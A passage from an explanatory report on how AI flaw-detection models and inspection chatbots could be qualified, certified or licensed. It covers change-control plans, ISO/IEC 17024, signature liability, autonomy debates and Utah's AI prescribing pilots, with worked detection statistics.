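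Regular testing can detect large changes. If a chatbot normally answers 95% of 300 test questions correctly, it gets about 15 wrong. A fall to 90% would raise that to about 30, which is too many to be due to chance. But if an update affected only the answers on one subject, and that subject made up 1% of the questions, the chatbot would get at most three more wrong, and the company probably wouldn't notice. The company would need extra questions on the subjects where a wrong answer could do the most harm, such as acceptance limits.

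EASA's distinction between verified and unverified output offers a simpler solution. If a Level III checks every statement against the current code, the company doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's version staying the same. An unannounced update might waste the Level III's time, but the Level III could still catch any errors it introduced. A company that wants to save time by checking less would need a fixed version and evidence about that version.

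### Agreeing on changes in advance

American medical regulation offers a compromise between freezing a model for years and letting it change freely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may still require one.

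European device rules have a similar boundary. A significant change requires a new conformity assessment, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One example is using a model for a purpose outside the manufacturer's agreed limits. The requirement applies even to a hospital that changes a model for its own use. Under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications.

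EPRI's field trial shows where an inspection plan of this kind could help. Its team retrained the model on site to remove false flags, a repair that EPRI's own proposal would rule out for a qualified model. A plan could allow it on conditions like these:

- The developer may retrain only to reduce false flags from a named harmless feature, such as the ends of the tubes.
- The new version must flag every flaw that the old one flagged in a secret test set.
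- The qualification body, not the developer, runs the test and keeps the data.
- The plant keeps the old version ready and returns to it if the number of flags moves outside an agreed range.

Such a plan would protect inspection less than it protects medicine. A hospital may see hundreds of patients with a disease in a year and learn within months which diagnoses were wrong. A plant may have no cracks during an outage, so almost all the evidence about missed flaws has to come from the secret test set. With 60 flaws, that set could still fail to show that an update had made the model worse at finding a few per cent of cracks.

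The plan would also have to stay narrow. The parties can agree in advance on how to remove false flags from tube ends because they know what tube ends look like in the data. But they can't write a meaningful test for a crack type nobody has seen yet, or assume that a model will work with a new probe, so changes like those would still need a full qualification.

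## Whether an AI system could hold an inspector's certificate

Qualification approves one version of the software for a stated job. An inspector's certificate certifies a person, so under current rules an AI system can't hold one. ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people in any trade. The final draft of its new edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), defines a candidate as a "person who has fulfilled application requirements" and ability as a "person's capacity to perform a task". It also defines competence as a kind of ability, so on a literal reading software has no competence to certify, whatever its exam score. ISO/IEC (2026) published the new edition in March.

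The inspection schemes, ISO 9712 and SNT-TC-1A among them, also take a human candidate for granted.

The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 gives AI a role on the examiners' side. A certification body may use AI to watch candidates during an exam, for example, if it monitors the AI, has experts validate the results and provides human oversight. The body may not delegate the decision to certify. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers bodies that certify products, and software fits more easily under that standard.

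### The requirements one by one

If a certification body ignored the definitions and let an AI system apply, the British version of ISO 9712 would work out roughly like this:

| Requirement | Could an AI system meet it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Being a person | No | A company applies and answers for the system |
| Days of training, partly face to face | Makes no sense for software | Evidence about the training data |
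| Supervised experience | Not in its present form | A period of reading the same scans as inspectors, who don't see its results |
| Yearly eyesight test | Makes no sense for software | A scan of a reference specimen before each job |
| Written exam | A chatbot probably could | None needed |
| Finding flaws in specimens | A flaw-detection model could do the data-reading part | A larger blind trial |
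| Writing an instruction or procedure | A chatbot might | None needed, if experts mark it |
| The employer's authorisation for a job | Yes | None needed |
| Renewal every five years | Not in its present form | A new test for each version and each change of equipment |
| Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate | Not in its present form | Withdrawal of that version from every site |

Supervised experience is the hardest of these to replace because it lets a supervisor see what a trainee does when a bracket hides half the weld or the foreman is in a hurry. A model could process 450 days' worth of recorded scans in an afternoon, but that would not show how it handles such situations.

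Checking the model on a reference specimen with a known flaw is a reasonable substitute for the eyesight test. The eyesight test is meant to catch a gradual decline in what the inspector can see, and the equivalent for a model is a decline in the incoming data, perhaps because of a worn probe. If the model no longer flags the known flaw, the job should stop.

A certificate also covers one person, who can work in only one place at a time, whereas a single model could read scans from a hundred plants in the same week. If 5% of inspectors can't recognise a certain type of crack, inspectors as a group will miss about 5% of those cracks for that reason. If every plant uses the same model and it can't recognise them, the plants will miss them all. That is a good reason to set the model a harder test than any one inspector takes.

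### What a signature does

An inspector who signs a report confirms that the inspection followed the procedure and that the results are true. The owner can then put the part back into service, and anyone who investigates a later failure knows whom to ask. If a careless report leads to an injury, the victim will usually sue the inspector's employer, which has the insurance, although in many countries the inspector can be liable too. The certification body can also suspend or withdraw the inspector's certificate. Software has no money or career to lose, so, as Davis points out, responsibility for its mistakes falls on the company and the qualified people who approved the document.

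The inspector who signs off a part isn't always blamed if it later fails. In July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 111 of the 296 people on board. United's engine shop had passed the disk in a dye inspection about 760 flights earlier. In its 1990 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the disk already had a detectable crack at that inspection. The Board did not single out the inspector, and gave the probable cause as the failure of United's inspection and quality control procedures to take enough account of human limitations.

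If a model had cleared that disk from recorded data, investigators could have rerun the same version on the same data and seen exactly what it missed. They can't do that with a person's memory of a shift more than a year earlier. But they would still have had to decide whether the developer, the airline or whoever approved the model was at fault.

Inspectors also have to refuse to sign if they did not follow the procedure, or if they couldn't reach part of the weld and the report doesn't mention it. A manager who wants the plant running again may pressure them to sign, but an inspector who gives in risks losing the certificate they need for their next job. Software can refuse in a sense, by rejecting a file from the wrong probe. But the company waiting for the result may control the software's settings, so an independent body would need to lock them.

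### The case for keeping AI a tool

Lloyd's Register and EPRI both want a qualified person to remain in charge. EPRI Journal reports that in a reactor vessel head inspection, the signs of a problem may take up a quarter of an inch in four miles of data. EPRI's Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio argues that AI should take over the monotonous searching and leave the difficult judgements to analysts, who are much better at them.

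Having an analyst review the AI's flags requires the fewest new rules, and the analyst can use information that isn't in the scan. An analyst who doubts a flag can read the last outage's report, ask whether anyone has repaired the weld, or order a second test. Davis compares today's chatbots to a newly certified inspector who is eager to work but needs supervision, and companies already know how to supervise new inspectors.

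The weak point is that an inspector who reads only the data flagged by the model still signs for all of it. EPRI Journal reports that the model flagged about 3% of the data on average in field trials. A more accurate report would state which regions the inspector read and which version of the model cleared the rest, and the plant's owner would sign for the decision to rely on the model.

### The case for letting a system decide alone

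No one appears to have published a full argument for autonomous AI in inspection, but there is one in medicine. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is a JAMA commentary that the investment firm Khosla Ventures hosts on its website. It disputes the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that the best care will come from doctors with AI and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

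One argument for full autonomy in inspection is that human review can lower the share of flaws found. In the earlier example, the model flagged 95% of flaws, but an inspector who saw only the flags dismissed some real cracks, which lowered the share found to about 90%. Acting on every flag would keep it at 95%. The model's output is already final for everything it doesn't flag, so full autonomy would change only what happens to the flags.

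Whether it is worth acting on every flag a model raises depends on the cost of a false call. A foundry could let a model scrap every suspicious casting if each one costs a few dollars. A nuclear plant can't cut open a vessel head 32 times to find one crack, so for now a person has to sort the flags.

An AI system could also take a harder test than human inspectors do. Many tests in the nuclear industry require inspectors to find only 80% of the flaws, while a model could be required to find 59 out of 59, enough to support a claim of 95% detection. The approval could cover only one component and one probe, with qualified analysts on call for anything else.

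The trial would still provide little evidence about rare cracks. If 2% of real cracks are of a type the model can't detect, there is about a 30% chance that 59 randomly chosen flaws include none of them. An inspector reading all the data might notice such a crack in service, but with a fully autonomous system the first sign could be a leak.

### The case for a licence

The third proposal also comes from medicine. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue that this approach suits generative AI poorly, because one model can interpret test results, adjust doses and advise patients. They propose licensing such systems much as states license clinicians.

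Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how an AI system could be licensed for clinical work. The system would first pass technical tests for each skill, the equivalent of national board exams. It would then work under supervision in accredited hospitals, as a new doctor does in a residency. The licence would list its permitted functions, patients and degree of autonomy, and each hospital could restrict these further. Every year the developer would rerun updated tests and report clinical results. A board could demand corrections or suspend the licence, and would publish its decisions.

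Licensing an AI system for inspection could follow the same steps. A chatbot or flaw detector would take a written exam or a blind trial, depending on its job, then work for a period under Level III supervision. Its licence would list the components, probes and codes it may work with, and the system would be retested each year on new flaws or questions.

The proposal's treatment of liability is its most useful part for inspection. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a high-risk function. As the system gained autonomy, liability would move to the developer. Under this scheme, a developer whose model cleared welds on its own would have to pay for the cracks the model missed, and the developer's insurer would probably ask for better detection data than most developers now publish.

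Penn LDI reports that Wachter, Alon Bergman and Zeke Emanuel have endorsed the licensing approach, which they think matters most for AI that plans and carries out tasks without supervision. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the proposal, calls it "a clever thought experiment" and doubts that it would be easy to decide who is responsible or to find regulators with enough expertise. Responsibility would be just as hard to settle for a chatbot like Anita, because ASNT supplies the documents, another company may supply the language model, and an inspector writes the question.

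Enforcement is another difficulty. A plant can hire someone else if a board suspends one inspector, but if the board suspended a model in the middle of the spring outages, several reactors might have to wait because too few human analysts were left to do the work. The board would be under great pressure not to suspend the model's licence.

Passing the written exam would also be weak evidence of competence. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models can excel at test questions and still invent facts or give unpredictable answers in practice. A licence also seems unnecessary for software that looks for cracks in one kind of tube, since ordinary qualification can test nearly everything it does. A licence makes more sense for a chatbot that answers questions on every method and code, which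 is the tool Aldrin had in mind.

American law would need to change before an AI could hold a medical licence. Most state laws on medicine and pharmacy assume that licence holders are human, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, and some states have passed laws to keep licences limited to humans. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe without human sign-off, but it had not left committee by April 2026.

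### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an app from Nolla Health practise medicine under supervision without a licence. The app assesses adults with mild to moderate acne from photographs and a medical history, and prescribes creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It may not prescribe pills, and it must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a doctor.

Supervision in Utah's AI prescribing pilot loosens in stages. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, gives the same numbers but counts prescriptions instead of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence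 Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter stages. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first. A company can apply for the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and it has missed none of the cases it should have refused. The final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident that the rate of errors they would recognise was below about 3%. If they found none in 500, the limit would be about 0.6%. The table shows the chance that reviewers would see at least one error. The reports don't give the size of the weekly sample, so the last column uses an assumed 20 cases.

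| True error rate | First 100 cases | First 500 cases | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

The stages should therefore expose a system that is often wrong, but not one that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases. This limitation may be acceptable for low-risk products such as acne cream.

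The 95% agreement rule is less strict than it looks if a company applies it to only 100 cases. A system that physicians agree with 93% of the time would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The result also depends on how the company counts agreement. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. The figure was 97% if approval by either of two physicians counted. Doctronic would pass a 95% rule only with the second figure. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, though the state has started an independent review.

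Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April called for the state to suspend it. The state has since raised the requirement for leaving the first stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. Inspection could use the same rule for types of flaw, since a model tested on 250 easy cracks and three hard ones could score well overall even if it missed all the hard ones.

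The physician Eric Bressman, who led the licensing proposal, said that in the earlier pilot Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". The state disagrees. Every prescription is issued under a human physician's licence, and the company must carry insurance that covers AI errors or insure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from excluding liability for harm to patients in its terms of service. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled how to divide the blame, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

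An inspection company couldn't use these stages unchanged, because nearly all its early cases would be sound welds. If one weld in 1,000 has a crack, the first 500 have only a 39% chance of including a cracked one. Inspectors and the model could agree on all 500, and the company would have learned a lot about false calls but almost nothing about misses. It would need about 29,000 welds to encounter 29 cracks. So each stage would have to include planted flaws, either in specimens or in the recorded data.

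### What the rules would have to allow

The ASME code would have to change before a model could analyse American reactor data without human review. ASME would need to finish defining autonomous analysis and decide how Appendix VII's training hours and exams for examiners apply when no examiner reads the data.

The final stage of the performance demonstration would have to change. In EPRI's two-stage exam, only the human candidate has to stay within a limit on false calls. Without the candidate, the model would have to meet that limit and size the flaws itself. A model tuned to miss nothing could easily exceed the limit. The NRC would then have to adopt the revised code. European plants might be able to use such a system sooner, since ENIQ's recommendations already cover full autonomy, but their national regulators would still have to accept it.

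Aviation has a more explicit signature rule. Under Part 43 of the US federal aviation regulations, the maintenance record must include the signature, certificate number and certificate type of the person who approves the work. An autonomous flaw detector couldn't provide these. The FAA might not need to change that rule, because a mechanic could sign for the aircraft and rely on the detector's result, but it would have to change the requirements that a qualified inspector perform and interpret the test. In Europe, a detector that worked alone would fall outside EASA's first AI proposal and need further rules.

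Mechanics already sign for work done with a torque wrench without checking each bolt by a second method. Regulators could treat a flaw detector the same way. But a workshop can check a torque wrench against a known load in minutes, while checking a flaw detector requires a set of cracked parts that its developer has never seen.
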